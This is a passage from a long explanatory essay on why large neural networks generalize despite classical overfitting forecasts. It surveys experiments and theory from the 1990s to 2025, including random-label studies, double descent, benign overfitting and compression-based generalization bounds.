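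But by 2001, Sarle expected overfitting from some training methods and not from others. The forecast does not cover ordinary gradient descent on one example at a time, the ancestor of today's training methods, or early stopping, which means halting the training when the error on held-out examples stops improving. For people who stopped early, he recommended lots of hidden units and saw no upper limit on the number except the computing required.

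### Oversized networks that did well

*Overfitting in Neural Nets*, a conference paper that Caruana, Lawrence and Giles published in 2000, gives the clearest evidence that premise 1 describes a real belief. It opens with the conventional wisdom that networks with excess hidden units generalize poorly, and cites Baum and Haussler for the theory behind it. It then reports that people who trained large networks on real problems often did not find the overfitting they expected. The earliest such report Caruana, Lawrence and Giles knew of was by Gale Martin and James Pittman, who in 1991 trained networks to read hand-printed letters and found "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's capacity helped.

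In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote down some questions he had while refereeing papers for NIPS, the main conference on neural networks. One was "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" He took the lack of overfitting to be already familiar.

Peter Bartlett, whose result on the size of weights came up earlier, approached the same fact as a theorist. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, observes that the VC bounds "seem loose", because networks often succeed with considerably fewer training examples than weights. He replaced the number of weights with a limit $A$ on the total magnitude of the weights coming into any one unit. For a network with $\ell$ layers, $n$ input values and $m$ training examples, the error on new examples exceeds an estimate based on the training examples by at most a term that behaves like

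$$(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}}$$

where $c$ is a constant and further logarithmic factors are left out. The number of weights does not appear, so one could add any number of units without changing the term, as long as the weights stayed small.

This was still a guarantee, and a loose one. With two layers, 3,072 inputs, $A = 10$ and $c = 1$, the term drops below 1 only after about eight million examples. Bartlett offered it as a plausible explanation for networks whose weights turn out small. It applied to networks of smooth, bounded units, and Zhang and colleagues later noted that it does not cover the ReLU networks that have mostly replaced them.

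In experiments from 1996 and 1997, Steve Lawrence, Lee Giles and Ah Chung Tsoi used tasks for which they knew the lowest possible training error. They found that gradient descent often failed to get near it, even in networks with more weights than examples. Sarle concludes from their work that extra weights made a good solution easier to find, so an oversized network could have lower error on both the training examples and new ones. On this account, large networks escaped overfitting partly because training in the 1990s was too weak to fit the data exactly. That reason no longer applies to networks like those of Zhang and colleagues, which reached zero training error.

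Caruana and colleagues compared networks with polynomials by fitting both to 21 noisy points from a sine curve. The order-10 polynomial fitted well and the order-20 polynomial swung widely, much as in Bishop's example. Networks with 2 hidden units (7 weights), 10 (31 weights) and 50 (151 weights) all fitted well, even though the largest had seven times as many weights as there were points and was trained to completion.

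Caruana and colleagues then tried a harder curve, gentle on the left, where they placed 5 points, and wavy on the right, where they placed 15. No polynomial fitted both halves well. One of order 6 fitted the gentle half but was too stiff for the wavy half. By order 10, the polynomial did better on the wavy half but was overfitting the gentle one. Networks with up to 100 hidden units fitted both halves without much overfitting when trained by gradient descent. With conjugate gradient, a faster method popular at the time, the same networks had lower training error but overfitted significantly.

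In this last comparison, the architecture and the data were the same, so the hypothesis class and its VC dimension were too. Only the search method differed. The result is small-scale evidence for premise 3, from sixteen years before the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Whether these networks overfitted depended on how they were trained, which also limits what one can say about neural networks in general.

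Caruana and colleagues ran a broader test on seven problems, including pronouncing English text, modelling a robot arm, and steering a car from camera images. They kept the training sets small, at 100 to 1,000 examples, so that overfitting could occur, and varied the networks from 2 to 800 hidden units, or up to about 100,000 weights. The largest networks did worse than mid-sized ones on only three of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many repeated runs to establish. Using a network that was slightly too small generally hurt performance more than using one that was far too large.

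Most of these results depend on early stopping, however. Caruana and colleagues say that networks of all sizes overfit on some problems, and in the pronunciation task even the small ones got considerably worse when trained too long. Their experiments contradict the belief that using a smaller network solves overfitting.

### Random labels

Researchers in the 1990s had seen large networks do well, but usually with early stopping, a penalty on large weights, or training too weak to fit the data. These restraints might have kept the networks from using their full capacity. Zhang and colleagues removed the restraints and tested whether the networks could memorize their training data.

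They tested several architectures on CIFAR-10. Two were convolutional networks, small versions of Google's Inception and of AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. The others were plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. They also tested Inception without batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers and often improves results. The table gives test accuracy for networks trained on the true labels, first without regularization (any added method for limiting overfitting) and then with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The last column gives training accuracy on random labels.

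| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, no regularization | Test accuracy, weight decay | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 86.03% | 100% |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 83.00% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 77.36% | 99.82% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 53.35% | 100% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 50.39% | 99.34% |

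Without regularization, every network trained on the true labels classified all the training photographs correctly. Weight decay changed test accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, while the choice of architecture changed it by 35. Adding randomly cropped copies of the photographs helped more, raising the convolutional networks' accuracy by three or four points. Early stopping would not have improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. So regularization helps, but it was not the main reason that some networks did well.

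In other runs, Zhang and colleagues corrupted the images instead of the labels. They scrambled the pixels, using either one fixed rearrangement for every photograph or a different one for each. At the most extreme, they replaced each photograph with random noise of the same average brightness and spread. The networks still fitted their training sets. They began to fit sooner with scrambled or random pixels than with random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two pictures of dogs do.

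Zhang and colleagues kept the same training settings throughout and found that random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, which *The paper that killed deep learning theory* puts at 1.5 to 3.5. Training did not stall or take vastly longer, so its difficulty gave no clear sign that the network was memorizing.

They also increased the share of photographs with random labels in steps from none to all. The networks fitted every training label each time, and the test error climbed steadily toward 90%, the error rate for guessing. When half the labels were random, a network therefore learned what it could from the correct labels and also memorized the random ones.

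ImageNet was a harder test, with 1,281,167 training photographs and 1,000 labels. A full-sized Inception network trained on random labels got 95.20% of its training photographs right but only 0.11% of the test photographs, about the same as guessing. Adding dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay only reduced the training score to 91.18%. With the true labels and all the usual regularization, the network got 77.84% of the test photographs right. When training on altered copies of the photographs was the only regularization, it got 72.95%, and with no regularization it got 59.80%.

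The unregularized network's test accuracy of 59.80% complicates premise 2. Its training accuracy was 99.53%, and the gap of almost 40 points is overfitting by the definition in premise 1. Yet the network was right about 600 times as often as guessing would be, on a task with 1,000 possible answers. People who say that large networks don't overfit usually have this comparison with guessing in mind. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the training data, as the strongest form of the forecast holds, test accuracy would have been near 0.1%, so the 59.80% result refutes that form. A milder forecast, that a network this flexible would lose a lot of accuracy without regularization, was right about ImageNet.

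The experiments also rule out a family of explanations. Inception's gap on CIFAR-10 was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, though the architecture, photographs and training method were the same. Any quantity that depends only on those three things has the same value in both cases, so it can't guarantee a gap smaller than 90 points in either. VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability are all such quantities. Uniform stability measures how much the result of training can change when one example is replaced, and theorists had hoped it would succeed where VC dimension failed. An explanation of the 14-point gap has to involve the labels, or something about the trained network that varies with them.

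These results are consistent with Vapnik's bound, which allowed a gap of any size for networks like these. The experiments also don't show why the network trained on true labels generalized. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody had yet found a precise measure under which such enormous networks are simple.

Zhang and colleagues found that the textbook warning about models with zero training error failed for kernel methods as well as deep networks. Kernel methods are among the simplest in use. They have no layers, and mathematicians understand them well. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up their labels, weighted by similarity. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues solved for the weights that fit every training label exactly and got a test error of 1.2%, which regularization did not improve. On CIFAR-10,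 a similar method had a test error of 46% on raw pixels and 17% after the photographs passed through a layer of random convolutional filters. Regularization then lowered the 17% to 15%.

### Double descent

Zhang and colleagues tested a few fixed model sizes. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues studied how error changes with size by training a series of models, from ones too small to fit the training data to ones far larger than necessary. They found that test error falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. They named this pattern double descent.

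One of their experiments fitted a linear regression to random features of MNIST digits, using 10,000 training examples. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, one per example. In another, they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 digits. These networks have ten outputs, one for each digit, so they had 40,000 numbers to match, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. In both experiments, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve up to the peak, then fell instead of continuing to rise.

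Researchers had observed double descent before it had a name. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, the year of Baum and Haussler's paper, when the physicist F. Vallet and colleagues found it in a linear classifier trained on artificial data. They kept the model's size fixed and added examples, and the classifier performed worst when the number of examples roughly equalled the number of parameters. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved for certain cases that the classifier improves with distance from that point in either direction. By 2000 Robert Duin had published curves much like Belkin's for real data, with the number of features on the horizontal axis.

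These results appeared largely in physics and pattern-recognition publications and concerned linear methods, which may be why they did little to change the standard account. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin's work went significantly further, since it covered neural networks and collections of decision trees. They also point out that some methods show no peak. In Duin's curves, the linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin, improves steadily as features are added. Vallet and colleagues had already found that regularization helps near the peak. Double descent therefore depends on the training method, and a curve for one method is poor evidence about another.

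Curth and colleagues raise a sharper doubt about part of Belkin's evidence. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves. A tree can't grow beyond one leaf per example, so they then added parameters by averaging more and more fully grown trees. Error peaked exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

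Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied the leaves and the trees separately. Adding leaves gave an ordinary U-shaped or falling curve, and adding trees only reduced the error. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. They found the same in boosting, a method that adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. They make a similar case for linear regression, where the rule for choosing among solutions changes at the point of exact fit. If they are right, the second descent in these methods does not contradict the classical trade-off, because the horizontal axis shows first one way of growing a model and then another.

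They did not test deep networks. The main evidence on those comes from *Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 paper by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues. Nakkiran's team added parameters the same way throughout, by varying only the width of the layers in ResNet18, a common convolutional network. They trained each version for thousands of passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, and replaced up to a fifth of the training labels with random ones.

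With the original CIFAR-10 labels, test error levelled off around the point of exact fit and then continued to fall, without a clear peak. Mixing in random labels turned the plateau into a peak, and more noise made it higher. Noise also moved the peak toward wider networks, because noisier labels are harder to fit. On CIFAR-100 there was a peak even with no noise added.

Nakkiran and colleagues found the same shape when they varied training time and the amount of data. When they trained one large network on noisy labels for a long time, its test error fell, rose and fell again. They also trained translation models on German and English sentences. For some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentences gave worse results than training on 4,000, because the extra data moved the peak in test error to models of that size. They proposed that the shape depends on how many examples a given training procedure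 can fit, which depends on the length of training and the data as well as the number of parameters.

That helps to reconcile the older findings. In the 1990s networks were small and data often noisy, so adding hidden units could easily have moved a network toward the peak, raising test error as the textbooks described. Researchers who used networks well beyond the peak, or stopped training early, would have missed it. The classical curve accurately described one range of network sizes, but people wrongly extended it to sizes that few had tried.

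### Where large networks still overfit

Fitting noisy labels hurts performance on new data even well past the peak. In the experiments with partly random labels, Zhang and colleagues' networks got worse with every increase in noise, although they had far more parameters than the data required. More correctly labeled examples or early stopping can reduce the damage, but extra size alone did not prevent it.

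Adversarial training can cause overfitting even when the data is clean. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, to make a network get it wrong. In adversarial training, the program alters the training photographs this way at every step and trains the network to label them correctly. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported in 2020 that this produces severe overfitting on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and other collections. The error on altered test photographs reached its lowest point partway through training, then rose for the rest of the run while the error on altered training photographs kept falling.

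Stopping training when test error was lowest helped about as much as nearly all the improvements to adversarial training that other researchers had published up to then. In ordinary training on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang and colleagues had found no benefit from early stopping. So changing what the network is trained to do can be enough to bring overfitting back, even with the same photographs and labels. Rice and colleagues saw double descent when they varied network size, but it could not explain the rise in error during training.

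The classical forecast hardly applied to the way developers first trained the largest language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and training used most of the text only once. A model trained this way has little chance to memorize its data as a whole, and its success on new text is not evidence that overparameterized networks generalize.

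Good text is limited, though, and developers who run short have to repeat it. In 2022 Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic repeated a small part of the training text many times and did not repeat the rest. In one run they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up a tenth of what the model read. An 800-million-parameter model trained this way did no better than a model half its size. Performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repetitions, which they saw as a form of double descent.

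Repeating the whole training set evenly does less harm at first. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues ran about 400 experiments and found that up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Each further pass added less, until more computing brought no gain. A 2025 comparison by Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues suggests that the number of useful passes depends on the training task. They trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in words hidden at random places in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Those models kept benefiting from repeated text for about 100 passes.

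The closest match to the original forecast comes from Konwoo Kim and colleagues, also in 2025. They studied what a developer should do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power, mostly using 200 million tokens, which is tiny by current standards. With the usual training settings, making more passes over the text or adding more parameters eventually made the model worse on new text. This is the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve, found in modern networks with no artificial noise in the data.

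They could reverse the effect of size by tuning weight decay for each model. The best value was about 30 times what developers normally use, and with it the error fell steadily as the models grew. On CIFAR-10, weight decay had changed Zhang and colleagues' results by about a point, but here it determined whether larger models were better or worse. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* had recommended much the same approach, using too many hidden units with a penalty to shrink the surplus weights.

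## Why large networks generalized

According to premise 3 of the argument from precedent, the forecast failed because it assumed that training picks more or less at random among the functions that fit the examples. If so, a network's hypothesis class should contain many functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data, and something should keep training away from them. There is strong evidence that such functions exist. Researchers have several partial explanations of what keeps training away from them, and they disagree about whether classical theory already contained one.

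### Networks trained to fail

It is easy to make a network that fits its training examples and fails on new ones, if that is the aim. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained networks on two sets of images at once. One was the ordinary training set $D_t$. The other was a "poison" set $D_p$ of further images from the same source, which the training program pushed the network to get wrong. The program minimized

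$$\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}-\log p_\theta(x,y)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}-\log\,[1-p_\theta(x,y)]$$

where $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to the correct label $y$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the poison.

They ran this experiment on a collection of house-number photographs that comes with 531,000 extra images. An ordinary network and a poisoned network both labelled every training image correctly, but the ordinary one scored 97.1% on the test images and the poisoned one scored 28.2%. The two networks had the same architecture, starting parameters and settings, apart from $\beta$, so both solutions belong to the same hypothesis class.

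Bad solutions also lie close to the path of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained a network on a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, pausing every ten passes through the data to start a poisoned search from that point. Each search soon found a network with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run ended at 98.5% test accuracy.

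This doesn't show how common bad solutions are, because the poisoned search was designed to find them. In *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Behnam Neyshabur, Ryota Tomioka and Nathan Srebro had already judged that the vast majority of exact fits available to a large network "would horribly overfit". They didn't count these fits either, but their judgement is hard to doubt, because most possible labellings of unseen data contain many errors.

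Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label experiments count against one explanation, that gradient descent can reach only a small, simple part of the hypothesis class. If the reachable part were simple, a network trained on random labels would have failed to fit them, but it fitted them perfectly. So whatever keeps training away from bad solutions must still let it reach one when no better solution fits the labels.

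To find the source of the bias, Huang and colleagues also trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with eleven gradient methods and two others. Every version generalized far better than a linear model that fitted the training set equally well. The linear model had 298,369 parameters and scored 49%, while a neural network with slightly fewer parameters scored 92%. They concluded that much of the bias comes from the architecture and the loss (the quantity that training reduces), and less from the choice of optimizer.

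### The smallest weights that fit

In linear regression, we can work out exactly which solution gradient descent finds. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with inputs $x = (3,4)$ and target $y = 25$. Any weights with $3w_1 + 4w_2 = 25$ fit it exactly. The weights $(3,4)$ do, since $9 + 16 = 25$, and so do $(25/3, 0)$, which make no use of the second input.

Gradient descent starting from zero converges to $(3,4)$. The gradient of the squared error is $2(w\cdot x - y)\,x$, a multiple of $x$, so every step moves the weights along $(3,4)$. With a step size of 0.01, the first step adds $0.01 \times 2 \times 25 \times (3,4) = (1.5, 2)$, and the prediction becomes 12.5. The next steps reach $(2.25, 3)$ and $(2.625, 3.5)$, halving the remaining error each time. The weights approach $(3,4)$ because it is the only exact fit that is a multiple of $x$.

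It is also the exact fit closest to zero. Its length, or norm, is 5, compared with 8.33 for $(25/3,0)$. The same reasoning covers any number of examples. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and no row is a combination of the others, gradient descent from zero approaches

$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y,$$

the exact fit with the smallest norm. The starting point matters, however. From $(4,-3)$, where the prediction is also zero, the same steps lead to $(7,1)$, which has a norm of 7.07.

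A small norm does not guarantee good predictions. If the target depends only on the first input, the correct weights are $(25/3, 0)$, even though $(3,4)$ has a smaller norm. The choice of units also affects which fit has the smallest norm. With the weights $(3,4)$, the first input supplies 9 of the 25 and the second 16. If the second input is recorded in units ten times as large, its value falls from 4 to 0.4, and the first input supplies 24.6 of the 25 in the new smallest-norm fit.

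Zhang and colleagues discussed this bias as a possible clue to deep learning, but cautioned that a smaller norm does not always mean lower test error. When they preprocessed the MNIST digits before fitting a kernel method, the solution's norm rose from about 220 to about 390, while the test error halved.

### When fitting noise does little harm

An exact fit looks most dangerous when the targets are noisy, because the weights must then reproduce the noise too. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm fit predicts almost as well as the best possible linear rule anyway. (Peter Bartlett also worked on the VC-dimension estimate and the result on weight sizes, but this is a separate project.)

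The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. For each $k$, define two measures of how many directions remain after the top $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If $p$ directions remain and all have the same variance, both measures equal $p$. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least some constant times the number of examples $n$. When $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the extra error from fitting noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is, up to constant factors,

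$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The theorem also needs $r_0$ to be small compared with $n$, so that the fit doesn't distort the real pattern.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the inputs have variance 1 in five directions and variance 0.0001 in 100,000 others. Then $r_0 = 15$, $k^* = 5$ and $R_{k^*} = 100{,}000$. The expression in brackets is $0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015$, so, ignoring the constants, fitting all the noise adds an error of only about 1.5% of the noise variance.

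The weak directions make this possible because different examples barely overlap in them. In those directions alone, an example's product with itself is about 10, while its product with another example is typically about 0.03 in size, or 1/316 as much. The fit can therefore absorb one example's noise by adding weight along that example's component in the weak directions, and a new input picks up only about 1/316 of it. A thousand such remnants with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{1000}/316 = 0.1$ of a typical noise value, and squaring this gives the 0.01 in the formula.

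With only about 1,000 weak directions, the remnants would be as large as the noise, which corresponds to the peak in double descent. So in this setting extra parameters make noise less harmful, contrary to the U-shaped curve.

The conditions can be narrow. For inputs with infinitely many directions and variances that shrink like $1/(k^{\alpha}\ln^{\beta}(k+1))$, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the harm vanishes with more data only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. Many more patterns of variance work if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in their parameters, but even those violate its assumptions, and Bartlett and colleagues leave extending the theorem as an open problem.

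Label noise is also a problem for any theory that works by bounding the generalization gap. Suppose a tenth of all labels in a two-label task are wrong at random. Even the best classifier then disagrees with 10% of new labels. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a classifier that fits every training label must therefore have a gap of at least 10 points, however much data there is. No theory can guarantee that this gap shrinks to zero, even if the classifier's predictions are nearly as good as they can be.

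### How much of parameter space each function occupies

No one has an equally simple description of which solutions gradient descent tends to find in a deep network. But gradient descent may contribute little to generalization, perhaps because most parameter settings that fit the training data produce functions that generalize.

Many parameter settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Consider one unit that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. If each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, all seven are negative one time in 128, and the unit then outputs 0 whatever the inputs are. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, which can be labelled in $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, ways. A labelling chosen uniformly at random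 would therefore be all zeros only one time in $2^{128}$.

A single unit can represent only a few of those labellings. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied a network with the same seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, which can represent nearly all the labellings. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings. Some functions came up repeatedly, although a sample this large would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function were equally likely. The repeated functions tended to have short descriptions. The probability of a function $f$ was at most about $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is an estimate of its description length and $a$ and $b$ are constants.

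Trained networks might behave differently from random ones, so Chris Mingard and colleagues compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They used two-label versions of small image collections and recorded how a network labelled 100 test images. For each labelling, they estimated the probability that SGD would produce it and the probability that a random network would, given that the random network fitted the training set. The two probabilities agreed closely over many orders of magnitude. But drawing random networks until one fits thousands of images is infeasible, so the researchers estimated the probabilities for random networks using a mathematical approximation to very wide ones.

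In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues returned to the seven-input functions and varied the networks' bias toward simple ones. When they drew the starting parameters from a wider distribution, the bias weakened and the trained networks generalized worse on simple targets. They concluded that the normal bias cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. Roughly $2^K$ functions have a description of $K$ bits, so if all functions were equally likely, nearly all the probability would go to complicated ones. If each function instead has probability $2^{-K}$, every description length gets about the same total probability.

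This also fits the results with random labels. No simple function matches such labels, so the network ends up with a complicated one. When the labels have a simple pattern, functions that follow the pattern greatly outweigh those that memorize the labels.

#### Training without gradients

If this volume explanation is right, training methods other than gradient descent should also find networks that generalize. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested several methods that use no gradients in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). The simplest, "guess and check", draws random parameters until a setting fits every training example. On very simple tasks, the networks it found generalized much like those trained by gradient descent.

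The tasks had to be tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of training examples. If a random network gets each label right half the time, fitting 20 examples takes about a million guesses, and fitting 100 takes about $10^{30}$. The odds are better when the labels follow a simple pattern, but still not good enough for CIFAR-10.

Later work suggests that gradient descent does matter as networks get wider. In 2024 Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared random networks that fitted a few examples with networks trained by SGD. Extra width improved generalization only with SGD, while extra depth had a similar effect on both. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* examines matrix factorization, a simplified model whose parameters are several matrices multiplied together. It proves that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases, and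 does worse than gradient descent. Guess and check improves with more depth.

#### Measuring the volumes

Huang and colleagues used volume to explain why ordinary training avoids poisoned solutions. They measured the basin around each trained network, the nearby parameter settings with low loss, by moving away in 3,000 random directions until the loss passed a cut-off. For the house numbers, good solutions had basins at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than bad ones. Small differences in width can produce ratios this large when a network has many parameters, because each parameter adds a dimension. Their CIFAR-10 network had 269,722 parameters, so making a basin 10% narrower in every direction would shrink its volume by more than 12,000 orders of magnitude.

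The estimates are unreliable, though. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) shows that random directions nearly always miss the few in which the region extends farthest, so the method typically understates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. With an improved method, Scherlis and Belrose still found less volume around a poisoned network than around a normal one, but only after about step 30,000 of training. Before that, the poisoned network had more. They doubt that real training picks solutions in strict proportion to volume, but they endorse weaker versions of the idea. (Nora Belrose also co-wrote the essay that compares overfitting to scheming.)

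A large basin also does not guarantee a good solution. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, took networks trained on large sets of digits or photographs and measured their basins using only a small part of the data. These networks fitted the small part and did far better on new images than networks trained on it alone, yet their basins were smaller. Adding correct data almost always shrank the basins, and the larger basins of the poorer solutions shrank faster. Basin volume may therefore explain both why training avoids terrible solutions and why it misses the best ones when data is scarce.

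The volume account makes premise 3 less damaging to a priori reasoning. The architecture and the distribution of starting parameters determine the volume of parameter space each function occupies, so a theorist could in principle estimate that volume before training anything. To the extent that volume explains why large networks generalized, people could have made a better a priori forecast by counting parameter settings instead of functions.

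### Repaired bounds and why they failed

Other theorists tried to repair the guarantees. VC dimension has the same value for true and random labels, so a better bound had to use some feature of the trained network. In 2017 Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky, and separately Neyshabur and colleagues, proposed bounds based on how much each layer can stretch its inputs and on the margin by which the network scores the correct label above the others. Networks trained on true labels tended to do better on these measures than networks trained on random labels.

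Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested such bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They trained five-layer networks on larger and larger samples of MNIST, stopping when 99% of the training digits were classified correctly by a margin of at least 10. Each tenfold increase in the sample size $n$ cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 (roughly $n^{-0.43}$) but raised the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 (roughly $n^{0.68}$). The bounds grew because the parameters moved further from their starting values when there was more data to fit, and the bounds include that distance as a measure of complexity.

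Nagarajan and Kolter then built a problem in which no two-sided uniform bound can work. Such a bound guarantees that, for almost all training sets, every function in some class has a training error within $\varepsilon$ of its error on new examples. Restricting the class to the functions that the training method returns from typical training sets gives the smallest possible $\varepsilon$, but even this bound fails on their problem.

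In a version with round numbers, each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a signal coordinate equal to $y\sqrt{0.005}$, and a million random noise coordinates whose squares add up to about 1. There are 100 training examples. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier gets an example right when the weighted sum of the example's coordinates has the same sign as $y$.

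For a new example, the signal contributes $100 \times 0.005 = 0.5$ in the right direction. The noise contributes only about 0.01 in either direction, because independent noise vectors barely overlap, so the classifier is almost never wrong. Reversing the sign of all the noise coordinates in the training set changes this. The signal still contributes 0.5, but each example's own noise, which the weights have memorized, now contributes $-1$. The total is about $-0.5$, so the classifier gets every example wrong.

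Reversing the sign of the noise does not change its probability, so the altered training set is as typical as the real one. A bound that holds for almost all training sets must therefore also hold for most of the altered sets. On those sets, a classifier can have 100% error on the set and almost no error on new examples, so $\varepsilon$ must be close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a real network with 100,000 hidden units, which learned to tell which of two spheres of slightly different sizes a point was on. The network did well on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got every moved point wrong.

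For premise 3, this means that considering which functions training selects would not have been enough. A theorist could know the training method and the data source exactly, discard every function that training never returns, and still get no useful guarantee from a two-sided uniform bound. Such a bound requires training error to reliably predict error on new data for all the remaining functions on every typical sample, which is too strong a requirement.

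The proof does not rule out bounds that consider only functions with no training error, because the classifier's error on the altered set is high. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) uses this approach for linear regression and derives guarantees for smallest-norm fits, under conditions that generalize those of Bartlett and colleagues.

### Guarantees based on compression

A different kind of bound lets the guarantee vary from function to function. Before seeing the data, give every function $h$ in a countable class a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the result. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

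$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)\;\le\; L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If each of $N$ functions has weight $1/N$, this is the bound for a finite class. With unequal weights, the class can be infinite, and a function with a high weight gets a strong guarantee no matter how many others the class contains. A natural choice is to give more weight to functions with shorter descriptions. If a program can compress the trained network into a file of $C$ bits, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most about $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$.

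With 50,000 photographs and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a gap of at most 50 points requires a network that fits in a file of about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. For a gap of at most 10 points, the limit is about 180 bytes. The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues takes up 6.6 megabytes at 32 bits per parameter, so it would have to be compressed about 1,500-fold to meet even the 4.5-kilobyte limit.

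Unlike VC dimension, this measure distinguishes networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. Choosing one of ten labels at random for each of 50,000 photographs produces about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces those labels can almost never be stored in a shorter file. The bound on the gap between its training and test error is then about 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has only memorized.

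PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, apply the same idea to a probability distribution $Q$ over parameter settings. They replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with a measure of how far $Q$ departs from the prior $P$. A network that still works when its parameters shift slightly can be described by a wide $Q$, so it takes less information to specify. The bounds therefore express the link between large basins and generalization mathematically.

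Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained useful values from such a bound in 2017. They trained a network with about 472,000 parameters to sort MNIST digits into 0–4 and 5–9, using 55,000 examples, and then searched for a wide distribution of networks around it. Networks drawn from this distribution had a test error of 3.4%, and the bound guaranteed at most 16.1%. With random labels, the bound was about 135%.

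In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used stronger compression to get a bound of 58.2% on the CIFAR-10 error, which is below the 90% error of random guessing but far above the network's actual error. They reduced the bound to 16.6% by using part of the training data to set the prior weights. Wilson reports that later versions give non-vacuous guarantees for language models, some with billions of parameters.

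However, the bounds can be computed only after training, because the formula uses the result of compressing the trained network or measuring its cloud. They can explain why a particular network generalized, but they don't predict that training will produce a compressible one.

### Did the theory fail, or did people misapply it?

All sides agree that VC dimension and parameter counts do not explain why large networks generalize, but they disagree about how much of the older theory also fails.

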